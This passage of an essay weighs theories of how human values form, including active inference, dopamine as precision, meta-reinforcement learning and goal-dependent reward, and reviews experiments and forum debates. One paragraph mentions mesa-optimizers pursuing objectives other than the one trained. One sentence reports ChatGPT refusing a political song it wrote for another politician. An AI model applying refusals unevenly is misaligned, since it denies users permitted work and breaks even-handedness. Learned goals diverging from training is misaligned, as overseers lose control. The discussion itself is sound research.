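*D* measures how far the animal's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the best beliefs its model allows. *D* is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. The animal can lower *D* by improving its beliefs, and it can lower surprise by acting to change what it senses.

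Suppose Ruth goes outside expecting to be warm and feels cold. She can remove the mismatch by accepting that she is cold or by putting on a coat. Which she does depends on *precision*, the confidence her brain gives to a prediction compared with the evidence of her senses. She puts on the coat if the prediction of warmth has high precision, and accepts that she is cold if it has low precision.

Friston and his colleagues tested the idea on a standard problem from reinforcement learning. A car sits in a valley, and its engine is too weak to drive straight up to a parking place on the hill. It has to reverse up the opposite slope first and use the momentum. They built a training world with extra forces that carried the car to the parking place from wherever it started. For 16 trials they pushed the car around in this world while a program, with no control over the engine, learned to predict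 the car's motion. They then removed the extra forces and let the program use the engine to cancel its prediction errors. The program still predicted the motion it had learned, so it backed the car up the opposite slope, drove it to the parking place and kept it there, even in a simulated wind.

The program received no reward and formed no value estimates, but the researchers had chosen where the car should end up and built a world that took it there. They acknowledge the objection that they had done all the hard work, and reply that the desired outcome was in their minds, not in the program. This fairly defends their claim that a learner can behave well without reward. It helps less in explaining human values, because nobody raised Ruth in a world where everything she did led to Owen's happiness.

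### Preferences as probabilities

*Active inference and learning* (2016) keeps the aim of explaining perception, action and learning by a single quantity. *What is value* shows how prior beliefs can take the place of the costs and rewards in conventional models. In this later work, an agent has one set of probabilities for what it thinks will happen if it follows a plan, and another, *C*, for what it prefers. It chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*:

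*G* = −(expected information gain) − (expected ln *C*)

Information gain is how much the agent's beliefs about the world will change when it sees the outcome. The other term is lower when the plan is likely to lead to preferred outcomes.

Suppose Ruth is hungry, and her preferences give "fed" a probability of 0.9 and "hungry" 0.1. The natural logarithms of these probabilities are about −0.1 and −2.3, which differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. We could instead assign a reward of 2.2 to being fed and 0 to staying hungry. She can eat at home, where she is sure of a meal, at a café that is open 90% of the time, or at a market stall that has food left 60% of the time. In each case, she will find out only whether she gets to eat.

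| Plan | Chance of a meal | Expected reward | Expected ln *C* | Information gain | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home | 100% | 2.20 | −0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| Café | 90% | 1.98 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Stall | 60% | 1.32 | −0.98 | 0.67 | 0.31 |

Expected reward and expected ln *C* rank the plans in the same order, with the same gaps between them apart from rounding. If Ruth cared only about these two quantities, nobody could tell from her choices whether she was maximizing reward or fulfilling a prediction.

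With information gain included, the café ranks above a certain meal at home, because minimizing *G* here means matching the preferred probabilities, and the café's 90% chance of a meal matches them exactly. This would be an odd way to choose lunch, but the result changes if Ruth has a stronger preference for being fed. If "fed" has a preferred probability of 0.999, *G* is about 0.001 at home and 0.37 at the café, so she eats at home.

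*Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) proves when the two theories recommend the same actions. The agent has to know how its actions change the world and which states bring reward, and it has to infer the current state exactly. Its preferences also have to sharpen until, in the limit, only the most rewarding states have any probability. If several plans would then bring equal reward, the agent picks one that keeps its options open.

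Even under these conditions, the standard version of active inference is sure to maximize reward only when the agent plans a single step ahead. Suppose Ruth can take a bus that gets her to Owen's on time on 70% of days, or go to the station, where one of two trains will be running and a board shows which. The standard version recommends the bus because it compares fixed plans, and a fixed plan such as going to the station and taking the train from platform 1 works only half the time. A newer version, called sophisticated inference, takes into account that Ruth will read the board and choose the right train. Da Costa and colleagues show that this version can maximize reward over any finite number of steps.

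Active inference uses information gain to explain curiosity without adding a reward for it. Da Costa and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning models often explore by choosing at random or by adding a bonus for information, and they cite evidence that people explore deliberately and keep their options open. But a theorist who accepts innate rewards can count information among them. Information gain also can't explain why people in Bromberg-Martin's gambling game paid even to see results that were already certain, since they had nothing to find out.

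### Dopamine as confidence

Brain signals might distinguish between the theories if choices can't. In active inference, dopamine represents confidence. Friston and colleagues suggested in 2009 that it encodes the precision of predictions. More specifically, the later paper *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* says that the precision of an agent's beliefs about its plans plausibly describes how dopamine neurons fire.

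On this reading, the light in Schultz's experiment made the monkey more confident about what to do, so its dopamine neurons fired. The expected juice added no confidence, and missing juice reduced it. Friston and his colleagues think their proposal also explains why dopamine neurons respond to striking sights and sounds unrelated to reward, since a prediction can be precise whatever it is about.

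It also connects dopamine with movement. When Friston and his colleagues gradually lowered the precision of the car's predictions, the car first rocked back and forth more than necessary before climbing. With lower precision it wavered at the bottom of the valley, and eventually it made no attempt to climb. They compare this to Parkinson's disease, in which people lose dopamine neurons and have difficulty starting to move.

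*The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* argues that reward prediction errors are no use in games where the player has to work out the best choice afresh each time, because she can't learn it by slowly adjusting a value estimate over many games. That is a good reason to think people plan in such games. But most of the evidence for prediction errors comes from tasks that an animal can learn by repetition, and the argument doesn't count against them there.

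Steinberg's blocking experiment is harder for active inference to explain. In the 2009 version, dopamine strengthens or weakens a prediction error. The rats already expected the sugar water, so there was almost no error to strengthen when it arrived. Yet a burst of dopamine at that moment made them learn about the light. A defender could reply that the burst made the rats more confident in the plan to go to the port when the light was on. But a signal that makes an animal more likely to repeat what it has just done is very close to reward as defined here.

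*Variability in Action Selection Relates to Striatal Dopamine 2/3 Receptor Availability* (2020) used both kinds of model in a brain-imaging study of people. It gives being fed as an example of an active inference agent's "beliefs" about its goals. Da Costa and colleagues likewise recommend comparing how well the theories fit people's behavior. Such comparisons can show that one specific model does better than another on a particular task. But a researcher who can freely choose the preferences in one model and the rewards in the other can usually make them agree, as the lunch example shows.

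A better test would fix both in advance. Researchers could measure how strongly someone prefers a meal in one setting, then use each model to predict how she will choose between a guaranteed meal and a likely one in another. If they had to sharpen the preferences in a model after seeing her choice, the result would tell us little. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) still presents the two theories as different ways to formalize how a system perceives, decides and adapts.

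### The dark room

One objection to the idea that organisms avoid surprise is that they should then find a dark, quiet room and stay in it. *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem* (Friston, Thornton and Clark, 2012) discusses this objection as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston and his colleagues had already replied in 2009 that people do go to a dark room every night but can't stay there for long, because they would become dehydrated or short of sugar, and those states are surprising for a human body.

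Surprise depends on the animal's model. *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013) says that evolution and learning give agents prior beliefs that define what is surprising for them. So if Ruth's model gives spending a week in the room a probability of 0.01, the week has a surprise of 4.6, even if very little happens there and she can easily predict each minute. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might well expect to be in the dark.

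This answers the simple form of the objection. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior* (2026) gives the same answer to the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who had argued again that a creature trying to reduce surprise would rarely leave its room. But the answer makes the theory depend heavily on what an animal expects, and we say that bats expect darkness and people don't because we already know where each lives. *The Problems with Prediction* treats the dark-room problem as a group of related concerns. This one, about whether the theory rules anything out, seems to me the most serious for a theory of values.

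*Curious Inferences* (Seth, Millidge and colleagues, 2020) relies on curiosity instead. An organism that minimizes prediction error over the long term will explore, because what it learns helps it predict better later. In the equation for *G*, opening the door of the dark room has an expected information gain, while sitting still has almost none. The information gain term also explains why people don't stare at television static, which is unpredictable but teaches them nothing.

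Sun and Firestone (2020), whose article prompted that reply, argued that this useful kind of curiosity doesn't explain everything people do. People dance, read poetry, ride roller coasters and give to charity, and sometimes they seek out surprise for its own sake. Someone who rides the same roller coaster for the tenth time learns very little from it but may enjoy it as much as the first time. Someone who gives money anonymously to a stranger abroad may never learn what became of it.

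Another reply, from Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark in *Controlled Optimism*, is that organisms are biased toward predicting good outcomes. Sun and Firestone summarize the idea in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, using hunger as an example. You optimistically predict that you won't be hungry, the prediction fails, and you eat to make it true.

But people also predict bad outcomes without trying to bring them about. Ruth may be nearly certain that her train will be late, but she won't try to delay it. She may think Owen has only a 20% chance of getting the job abroad and still hope that he gets it. The later version of active inference can describe this because it separates what she thinks will happen from what she prefers. But calling the preference a prediction then needs a justification, since Ruth doesn't lower it when evidence suggests that the outcome is unlikely.

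Even some defenders of the theory reject the appeal to optimism. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) points out that an agent that seeks out dark rooms would also "optimistically" expect its usual state. Optimism in this sense only means that an agent acts on its preferences, whatever they are.

### Where the preferences come from

The philosopher Colin Klein thinks Sun and Firestone have exposed a weakness in how predictive theories explain motivation. He compares these theories to theories of grammar. Two theories of grammar might agree about which sentences are grammatical, yet one could be wrong about how speakers produce them. Similarly, a theory that fits everything people do might not describe how their brains do it. Klein wants to know how a predictive brain would produce motivation with limited space, time and energy.

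Van de Cruys and colleagues say that a prediction becomes a goal when it gains high precision. Predictions about the body's basic needs have high precision from birth. Others gain it through repetition, as habits do, or through social learning, as when someone adopts the expectations of parents or friends. No kind of prediction always takes priority. They give the examples of hunger strikers and martyrs, whose other commitments override their bodily needs.

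The innate predictions serve the same function as innate rewards. Keramati and Gutkin's formula has a set point for each bodily level, and active inference has a level that the body expects. Both can explain Robinson and Berridge's salt experiment in much the same way, and with both, researchers still have to find out what evolution built in.

Repetition is a less convincing source of values. Friston and his colleagues wrote in 2009 that rewards "are just sensory states that are visited frequently". Ruth passes the same bus stop every time she visits Owen, so she sees it at least as often as she sees him, but she doesn't care about it. If Owen had been unhappy for most of the years she had known him, she would have learned from repetition to expect him to be unhappy, but she would not have tried to keep him that way.

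A defender could answer that Ruth's prediction of Owen's happiness has gained more precision than her predictions of the bus stop or his unhappiness, but we would then need to know why. If precision grows when things turn out well, something in the brain has to register that they did, and reward is the obvious candidate. If it grows because Ruth admires people who are loyal to their friends, the explanation is social learning, and we would still need to know why she adopted their expectations and not those of people she dislikes.

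Seth and his co-authors defend the principle behind the theory more modestly. They think its lasting value lies in the testable hypotheses it generates, not in attempts to prove or refute it. That is a reasonable standard for a research program, but it means that evidence for a predictive account of friendship has to come from testing a specific hypothesis about how friendship develops, and the general principle doesn't supply one.

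### Prediction error as the basis of human values

Gordon Worley, who writes about AI alignment, has proposed that human values are made of prediction error. He wants a precise account of values so that people can build AI that respects them, and he thinks observing behavior leaves too much to guesswork. In his account, the brain is a hierarchy of control systems, each somewhat like a thermostat. Each system compares its input with a prediction and sends a good signal when they match and a bad one when they don't. He describes desire as what it feels like when the brain acts to reduce a high error.

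Worley likes the theory partly for its simplicity. It also fits his experience of meditation, in which every perception seemed to come with a positive, negative or neutral feeling. To avoid the dark-room problem, he supposes that evolution fixed some predictions, so they change slowly or never. He attributes exploration to a further control system that monitors the others. This system predicts a certain number of errors and makes the person restless when there are too few.

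One commenter objected that curious minds seek out unpredictable situations rather than avoid them. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often find it useful to reward a learner for reaching unpredictable states, so evolution might have done something similar. In Worley's model of the brain, a single system that seeks prediction errors would have to overcome all the systems that avoid them. The commenter also warned that familiar habits are weak evidence for the theory, because any creature that has learned how to get what it wants will behave predictably, whatever it wants. Someone who eats the same few meals every week may like those meals rather than familiarity itself.

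The commenter's best argument is that people use beliefs and desires differently in planning. If Ruth predicts that Owen will be at home, she relies on it and sets off. If she only wants him to be at home, she thinks about what to do if he isn't, and perhaps calls him first. Treating the desire as a prediction would remove her reason to call.

Another problem is that fixing a prediction so that it can't change might give the brain a stubborn false belief without any plan for making it true. To make it true, some part of the brain has to learn which actions reduce the prediction error, and the commenter pointed out that this part would be a reinforcement learner with the error as its reward signal. Another participant replied that a prediction can cover a sequence of events. If you think people are about to sing "Happy Birthday", you are already predicting the next 30 seconds, so the prediction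 could guide what you do during that time. This might explain how someone carries out a familiar routine, but it is less clear how it would help Ruth find a new way to cheer Owen up.

In the same discussion, Worley said that he was happy to talk about set points instead of predictions, and that his idea increasingly looked like ordinary control systems that keep something in balance. This makes the proposal more plausible, because a set point doesn't have to be an accurate forecast. For example, many animals get far less sex than they seek, but a lower set point would not have helped them reproduce.

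It also leaves much less for prediction to explain. A person could have set points for blood sugar and social contact, and use her world model to work out how to reach them, without predicting that she will. Ruth's concern for Owen would need its own set point. If Turner is right about the genome, she must have learned it, and the need to reduce prediction error doesn't explain why she learned that one.

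## What does learning how to learn add?

When Ruth met Owen, she had some practice at making friends. She knew to ask what was worrying him and to notice which of her jokes fell flat, so she learned more about him in an evening than she would have in a month as a child. Psychologists call this *meta-learning*, in which experience with many tasks produces a procedure for learning new ones quickly. Reward may have shaped Ruth's procedure over many years, but the procedure could work quite differently from the slow strengthening that built it, and might even optimize for something other than reward.

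Harry Harlow described meta-learning in monkeys in 1949. He gave a monkey two unfamiliar objects, one of which always covered food, and let it choose six times while the objects swapped places at random. Then he started again with two new objects. At first the monkeys were slow to settle on the right object. After long practice, they needed only one trial with each new pair, because they stayed with the object they had chosen if it had food under it and switched if it didn't.

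### How dopamine could train a second learner

Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is important for planning, track an animal's recent choices and rewards and the current value of each option. The region therefore looks like a complete reinforcement learner, working alongside the dopamine system. In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) proposed that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal one. In their account, dopamine's prediction errors slowly adjust the connections in the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures linked to it over many tasks. The network's changing activity then carries out a second, faster kind of learning that needs no further change in the connections.

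This happens only if the tasks are related and the network receives information about the latest action and reward. The network also has to be *recurrent*, meaning its activity feeds back into it, which preserves information from one moment to the next.

Wang and colleagues at DeepMind tried this with an artificial network that played a *two-armed bandit*, a slot machine with two levers that pay out with different probabilities. Each game had new probabilities, and over many games an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the network's connections. The researchers then froze the connections and had the network play more games. It tried both levers and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms for the problem. It took longer to settle when the levers paid 60% and 40% of the time than when they paid 75% and 25%.

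A simple program that keeps score shows how a learner can improve without changing its connections. It adds 1 to a running score whenever the left lever gives a reward or the right one fails to, and subtracts 1 whenever the right lever gives a reward or the left one fails to. It pulls the left lever if the score is above zero and the right one if it is below. Its choices change with the score, even though these rules stay fixed. In the trained network, the pattern of activity served as the score.

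Training also fitted the procedure to the kind of game. In one version, the two levers' chances of paying always added up to 1, and a network trained on such games found the better lever faster, because each pull gave evidence about both levers. Suppose one lever pays 75% of the time and the other 25%, and the player doesn't know which is which. If she pulls the left lever and it pays, the chance that it is the better one rises from 50% to 75%, and a second win raises it to 90%. If the first pull loses instead, the right lever is more likely to be the better one, even though she has never pulled it.

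The fast procedure can differ greatly from the algorithm that produced it. In a game where the probabilities were sometimes stable and sometimes changing, the slow algorithm had a learning rate of 0.00005, while the network adjusted its choices at rates orders of magnitude higher. The network also learned faster when the probabilities were changing, as people did in an earlier experiment.

### What the simulations reproduced

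The theory explains why dopamine neurons sometimes respond to things an animal has worked out but not yet experienced. In one experiment, monkeys looked at targets on the left or right. Only one target brought juice, and the targets occasionally swapped roles. Once a monkey found that one target had changed, its dopamine neurons responded differently to the other as soon as it appeared. The simulated prediction errors changed in the same way, because Wang and colleagues calculated them using the expectations of the prefrontal network, which had learned that the two targets change together.

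In another simulation, something that looked like planning emerged from model-free training. Suppose Ruth takes a bus that usually goes to the market, but a diversion brings her to the harbor, where she enjoys the afternoon. If reward strengthens what she did, she becomes more likely to take the bus again. If she plans, she takes the tram, which usually goes to the harbor. People and rats often choose like planners in laboratory versions of this problem, and so did the trained network with its connections frozen. Planning may therefore be partly a skill that people learn through reward, and they might then use it for purposes that played no part in their learning it.

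The network also learned to solve Harlow's task after a single trial with each new pair of images. However, only 14 of the 50 trained networks reached the best performance, and the published learning curve averages only those 14.

In the last simulation, Wang and colleagues gave the network the prediction error as information about recent reward. Changing that signal artificially changed the network's next choices, even though its connections were frozen. So when researchers stimulate an animal's dopamine neurons and it returns to a lever a moment later, the stimulation may have changed its neural activity rather than its connections. This explanation is less plausible for Steinberg's rats, which still behaved differently a day after the stimulation, because a pattern of activity is unlikely to last that long.

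All six simulations reproduced existing findings, though the researchers looked for similar patterns rather than a precise match to the data. They also made falsifiable predictions. For example, disrupting brief dopamine signals early in training should interfere with the development of planning, and inactivating the prefrontal network should remove the signs of planning from dopamine responses.

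### Tests in mice and rats

*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tests the two kinds of learning most directly. The orbitofrontal cortex is the part of the prefrontal cortex above the eyes. Mice chose between two spouts, one of which was more likely to have water, and the better side changed without warning every 60 to 80 trials. Over several weeks, the mice learned to use their recent rewards to decide where to lick.

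The researchers gave five mice a light-sensitive protein that stops connections from growing stronger but leaves existing ones intact. They switched it on in the orbitofrontal cortex for three seconds after every choice, over 30 sessions. These mice were slower than five comparison mice to learn to rely on recent rewards. The researchers did the same to five mice that had already mastered the task and found no detectable effect. Those mice could still adjust when the better side changed, even though the light blocked the strengthening that had helped them learn to do so.

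Trained mice still relied on activity in the region. When the researchers silenced it on about 13% of trials, the mice largely stopped using past rewards for that choice and instead favored one side. They mostly recovered on the following trials.

This is good evidence that one brain region can take part in both slow and fast learning. But the light did not block every kind of change in connections, so trained mice may still have relied on another kind. The experiments also didn't test whether dopamine drives the slow learning, which is essential to the theory. Researchers disagree about what the value signals in this region do. Hattori and colleagues found that silencing the region just before a choice reduced the mice's use of past rewards, but *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and colleagues, 2022) argues that in rats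 these signals guide learning rather than choice.

In the preprint *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) tracked prefrontal activity while four rats learned a rule that made recent rewards misleading. They trained the rats in a maze with three feeding areas, each with two food ports. Going back and forth within an area made food there less and less likely, and the chance of food recovered only when the rat went to another area. On the first day, the rats tended to stay until the food ran out. By days five to seven, they were making short trips from the best area to a poorer one and back, often returning even if they had found food in the poorer one.

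The researchers used neural activity in the medial prefrontal cortex to estimate how attractive leaving an area was to the rat. Early in training, finding food made leaving less attractive and finding none made it more attractive. Later, these two outcomes no longer moved the estimate in opposite directions, because the rats had learned that an area runs low on food whether or not the last visit yielded any. In three of the four rats, the activity also began to reflect an area's recovery before the rat found out whether there was food.

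So the rats had changed how they learned from reward, and their prefrontal activity had changed with it. But Sun and colleagues did not measure or block changes in connections, so they could not show what had produced the new activity. Their results are consistent with the 2018 theory but do not test its claim about dopamine.

### Better learning without new values

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, thinks people have read too much into the bandit result. In a comment on *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, he calls it "extremely basic RL theory". A player who can't see which lever is better has to rely on past results, so any training that makes her play well will make her choices depend on those results. Shah accepts that one can call this a learning algorithm, but thinks anyone who knew the theory should have expected it. His objection doesn't affect the experiments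 with mice, since theory alone can't show which part of a brain does the learning or whether learning continues when connections can't grow stronger.

The bandit result also doesn't show that a learner can acquire new values. The network found the rewarding lever faster, but its training had rewarded it for doing so all along. Ruth's skill at getting to know people doesn't explain why she cares about Owen either, since a salesman could use the same skill to sell him a car.

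A learned procedure could still aim at something other than reward. Suppose that in every training game the better lever had also been the brighter one. Reward would have strengthened a procedure for finding the brighter lever as much as one for finding the more rewarding lever. Only a game in which the dimmer lever gave more reward could show which procedure the network had learned. Alignment researchers use the term *mesa-optimizer* for a learned procedure that searches for ways to achieve an objective, and they worry that this objective may differ from the one that training rewarded. The bandit games weren't designed to test for this, and the network received its latest reward as an input, which made reward easy to track.

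Beren Millidge, one of Seth's co-authors on curiosity, thinks people often plan for things other than innate reward. When Ruth is very hungry, she mostly plans how to find food, so her goal is much the same as what would trigger reward. When she is fed and comfortable, she could plan for almost anything. In 2023, Millidge proposed that people's goals at such times come mainly from language and culture.

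### How honesty could become rewarding

Millidge warned that his proposal goes well beyond established science and is almost certainly wrong in many details, although he believes its central idea. He proposes that most of the cortex builds a world model by prediction, while the basal ganglia, a group of deep structures that includes the striatum, learn directly from reward. In his account, the prefrontal cortex learns through reward how to direct the world model over longer periods. He compares the prefrontal cortex to a controller that learns how to prompt a language model, a program trained to predict text, while keeping track of what the prompts are for.

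Ruth's honesty would begin with predicting what people will say and do. As a child, she hears people call one another honest or two-faced and hears stories about children who own up to breaking a vase. To make her predictions, she needs a concept that connects these cases. In Sotala's account, concepts group situations that brought similar rewards. Millidge thinks we group situations mostly in ways that help us predict, so Ruth could understand honesty before she cared about it.

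Ruth also hears people mention honesty along with goodness and fairness, so her brain represents these ideas similarly. Millidge thinks the brain learns how much reward to expect from each idea and extends this estimate to similar ones. Suppose Ruth's estimate for goodness is 10, and an idea takes on a share of that estimate equal to its similarity to goodness. If honesty has a similarity of 0.6, its estimate is 6. If she then hears the two mentioned together more often and the similarity rises to 0.9, the estimate rises to 9, even though honesty has never brought her any reward. Praise for telling the truth would raise it further. Millidge thinks much propaganda works through this kind of association. He also uses it to explain why people who agree with one of a party's positions tend to adopt other, logically unrelated ones.

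Now suppose Owen asks Ruth whether his novel is any good. She is warm and well fed, and in Millidge's view neither answer would bring her much innate reward, so she asks herself what she should do. Her world model can already predict what an honest friend would say. She can turn that prediction into a plan by supposing that she is the friend, so she tells Owen that the first half drags. Millidge calls this *conditioning* the world model on a value. It lets her choose an action without estimating the reward it will bring.

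In the last part of the account, honesty produces rewards of its own. The brain areas that release dopamine receive input from the cortex. Millidge thinks this is useful because the cortex can correct crude innate signals, for instance when someone recognizes that a snake is only a photograph. Through the same input, the thought of having been honest could trigger a reward, which would strengthen the thoughts that led to it. Over time, Ruth would form a habit of checking whether what she says is honest. Millidge expects such habits to outlast the beliefs that produced them, so she might keep checking even after she stopped believing that honesty mattered.

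Millidge thinks this general picture of the brain is about right, but he calls much of the rest highly speculative. The evidence differs a good deal from step to step:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Ruth learns what honesty is through prediction | Indirect: language models learn detailed concepts of human values by predicting text, and some studies find that they represent language much as the brain does |
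| Honesty becomes attractive through its neighbors | Indirect: familiar patterns in political opinion fit this, but other theories could explain them |
| Ruth plans by asking what she should do | Conjecture |
| The thought of honesty triggers reward | Partial: the cortex influences dopamine neurons, but that it can reward an abstract value is conjecture |
| Honesty becomes a habit of thought | Partial: mice gradually learn a procedure that depends on prefrontal cortex, but the extension to values is conjecture |

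Millidge also points to ChatGPT as support for the idea that approval spreads between related concepts. In 2023, it would write a heroic song about Joe Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. He doubts that its trainers had rated songs about either man, and suspects that it had generalized from a broader lesson about politics. OpenAI had not published the ratings, so this was a guess.

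This account explains more easily than shard theory how Ruth's feelings could change at once if she learned that Owen's kindness had been part of a bet. In Millidge's picture, the news would change how she represents Owen, and every estimate that depends on this representation would change too.

Whether Ruth's honesty would last depends mostly on the step in which honesty triggers reward. In Wang and colleagues' model, the prefrontal network supplies the value estimate, *V* in the temporal-difference equation. If Ruth's cortex supplied only this, her honesty would fade when it went unrewarded, like the monkey's estimate for the light when no juice came. For her honesty to last, her cortex would also have to supply *r*, the reward itself. If her estimate was 0.8 and each honest act brought an internal reward of 0.8, the error would be 0.8 − 0.8 = 0, and the estimate would not change.

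So evidence that the cortex sends predictions to dopamine neurons doesn't show that the cortex can reward someone for being honest. Millidge's account also needs some limit on which thoughts can trigger reward. Otherwise Ruth could reward herself just by imagining she had been honest, and would have little reason to say anything awkward to Owen.

### Are innate rewards ever scarce?

Byrnes, whose work had inspired many of Millidge's ideas, liked the proposal but disagreed with several parts. He cited Shah's criticism and said that he didn't find meta-reinforcement learning a great way to think about the prefrontal cortex. Someone may learn from experience that flashcards help her study, and also that it pays to flatter vain and powerful people. Only the first could be called learning to learn, but Byrnes suspects that the same part of the brain learns both in the same way, as useful abstract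 actions.

Millidge replied that he saw no great difference between learning abstract habits and meta-learning. His main point was that people have to learn how to plan and pursue long-term aims, and he said he was least sure about how this part of the prefrontal cortex works. Byrnes answered that meta-learning is only one kind of abstract habit. Byrnes's description seems better for values, since a habit of checking for honesty isn't a method of learning. It would also leave most of Millidge's account unchanged.

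Byrnes's doubt about scarce rewards is more serious. Millidge's argument depends on long periods in which innate rewards give people little guidance. Byrnes objected that someone who is neither hungry nor cold still wants to impress her friends, which he counts as an innate reward in the same sense as eating when hungry. Another commenter added that evolution had to build in drives for reproduction, probably including a strong drive for status, so these older drives would nearly always be active. On this view, innate reward still influences Ruth when Owen asks about his novel, because she cares what he will think of her.

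Millidge agreed that status is innately rewarding but doubted that this directly explains most human behavior, because people gain status by living up to whatever values those around them hold. The same drive can therefore produce very different behavior in a monastery and on a trading floor. Byrnes accepted that the link is often indirect. He said that social drives and his own circumstances had led him to see acting with integrity as good, and that he now feels some motivation to do so even when he is sure he wouldn't be caught doing otherwise.

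They also differed over language. Byrnes pointed out that a person can value only one of a word's two meanings, and that some people find it hard to put their values into words. Millidge replied that by "linguistic" he meant abstract concepts, which language shapes and helps people share. This makes his claim easier to defend, but it leaves open how much of a value comes from what people say and how much from watching what they do.

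The other commenter doubted that prediction is as independent of reward as Millidge's account suggests. Reward influences what people do and pay attention to, and so what they learn to predict. Millidge agreed that reward affects what a person experiences, but he still thinks the learning itself works mostly by prediction.

A con man is a difficult case for Millidge. The con man knows what an honest friend would say, because his work depends on imitating one. He can suppose that he is honest and predict what comes next at least as well as Ruth can, so neither the concept nor the ability to plan with it explains why she is honest and he isn't. Millidge could say that honesty has become rewarding for her and not for him. But if they both grew up hearing the same words praised, something other than language must explain the difference. Byrnes could say that the con man finds approval less rewarding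 than Ruth does. Telling the truth may also have gone badly for him as a child.

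## Can a person make a goal rewarding by adopting it?

Suppose Owen gets the job abroad, in Lisbon, and Ruth decides to learn 500 words of Portuguese before she visits him. A month earlier, remembering that *chave* means "key" would have given her no satisfaction. Now it gives her a little, and she keeps using the trick that helped her remember it. In shard theory, rewards come first and build a person's goals, but here Ruth's goal came first and seems to have made remembering the word rewarding.

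*Goal-dependent reward* is reward that an outcome triggers only because a person has adopted that outcome as a goal. If people can produce it at will, their innate rewards limit them much less than a list of those rewards (tastes, touches, friendly faces) would suggest. It might also explain why Ruth finds honesty rewarding and the con man doesn't, although they both know what honesty is. Perhaps she adopted honesty as a goal and he didn't, but we would still need to explain why she adopted it.

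### Where the points come from

Reinforcement learning takes reward as given, a gap that Juechems and Summerfield (2019), in *Where does value come from?*, call the "reward paradox". A program that learns to play Ms. Pac-Man receives its score through a channel its programmers built for that purpose, whereas a human player sees digits on a screen and has to care about them. Outside games, there is no score. The taste of an apple, for example, reaches the brain through the ordinary senses, and the brain has to work out its value.

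The usual explanation is that evolution built the conversion from taste to reward. Juechems and Summerfield accept this for needs such as hunger, but they doubt that it explains all rewards. A hamburger may be worth less to someone who is nervous about an exam, and even less to a committed vegetarian. They also point out that people work tirelessly to solve puzzles and climb mountains when the only apparent reward is finishing.

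Juechems and Summerfield extend Keramati and Gutkin's theory, in which reward is a fall in the distance between the body's state and a set point. They suggest that people learn new set points for things like financial stability, professional status and moral worth. If Ruth knows 300 words and her set point is 500, learning ten more reduces the distance from 200 to 190, which gives a reward of 10. Before she had the goal, learning the same ten words would have brought her no closer to a set point. In their account, people try to keep all their goals in balance, so Ruth would put her vocabulary aside if she fell badly behind on her rent.

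The formula runs into a problem when Ruth adopts the goal. Her distance from the set point jumps from 0 to 200, which should count as a reward of −200. Learning the words would only cancel this out, and because later rewards count for less, she ends up worse off than if she had never adopted the goal. If we instead count only progress toward a set point, and not changes to the set point itself, Ruth could collect as much reward as she liked by repeatedly setting herself the goal of touching her nose and meeting it. Either way, the reward a goal produces can't explain why a sensible person adopts it.

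*Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014) offers a way to separate these two things. It proposes that people select a goal in one phase and pursue it in another, and that they effectively value things differently in each. While Ruth is deciding whether to learn Portuguese, she might weigh the hours it will take against how much more she would enjoy the visit. Once she has started, what matters to her is getting closer to 500 words. She could therefore feel real satisfaction at each new word even if that satisfaction wasn't why she began.

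### Picking the worst on purpose

In most experiments on choice, the researcher asks people to pick what they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fulfills the instruction. *Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates* (Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav, 2019) separated reward from fulfilling the instruction. People first rated consumer products by how much they would like to have each one. They then saw sets of four products and had to pick the one they wanted most in some blocks of trials and the one they wanted least in others. Two studies had 30 people each, and those in the second made their choices in a brain scanner.

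Attractive sets of products made people faster at picking the best product and slower at picking the worst, by about the same amount. Earlier studies had also found that people choose faster when all the options are attractive. If the prospect of reward were speeding people up, it should have made them faster at picking the worst product too. Once the researchers took into account how well the products fitted the instruction, their attractiveness had no detectable effect on speed. The result was the same in a follow-up study in which people received one of the products.

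Activity in the ventral striatum and a region at the front of the brain usually rises with the value of what people choose. In these scans, it rose with how clearly the chosen product stood out as the right answer. When people had to find the worst product, for example, activity rose if they picked a very unappealing one from among three nice ones. But activity in the same network also followed how attractive the four products were overall, whatever the instruction. People's ratings of how much they liked each set did too.

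The instruction therefore changed what counted as a success without making an unwanted product desirable. This falls well short of showing that reward depends on the goal. Participants didn't have to learn anything from their choices, so we can't tell whether the brain activity would have strengthened whatever came before it. Frömer and colleagues also suggest that the activity might instead reflect the pleasant feeling of confidence people have when one option clearly fits the instruction and the choice is easy.

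### When winning matters more than the points

Goals seem to affect learning. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *Intrinsic rewards explain context-sensitive valuation in reinforcement learning*, reanalyzed data from a game that another group had given to 800 people. The players learned about pairs of pictures. In some pairs a win was worth 10 points and in others 1, but in every pair the better picture won 75% of the time and the worse one 25%. Later, the players had to choose between the worse picture from a 10-point pair, worth 2.5 points on average, and the better picture from a 1-point pair, worth 0.75. They chose the more valuable picture only 42% of the time.

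Molinaro and Collins think this happened because the players were learning from two things at once:

experienced reward = ω × success + (1 − ω) × points

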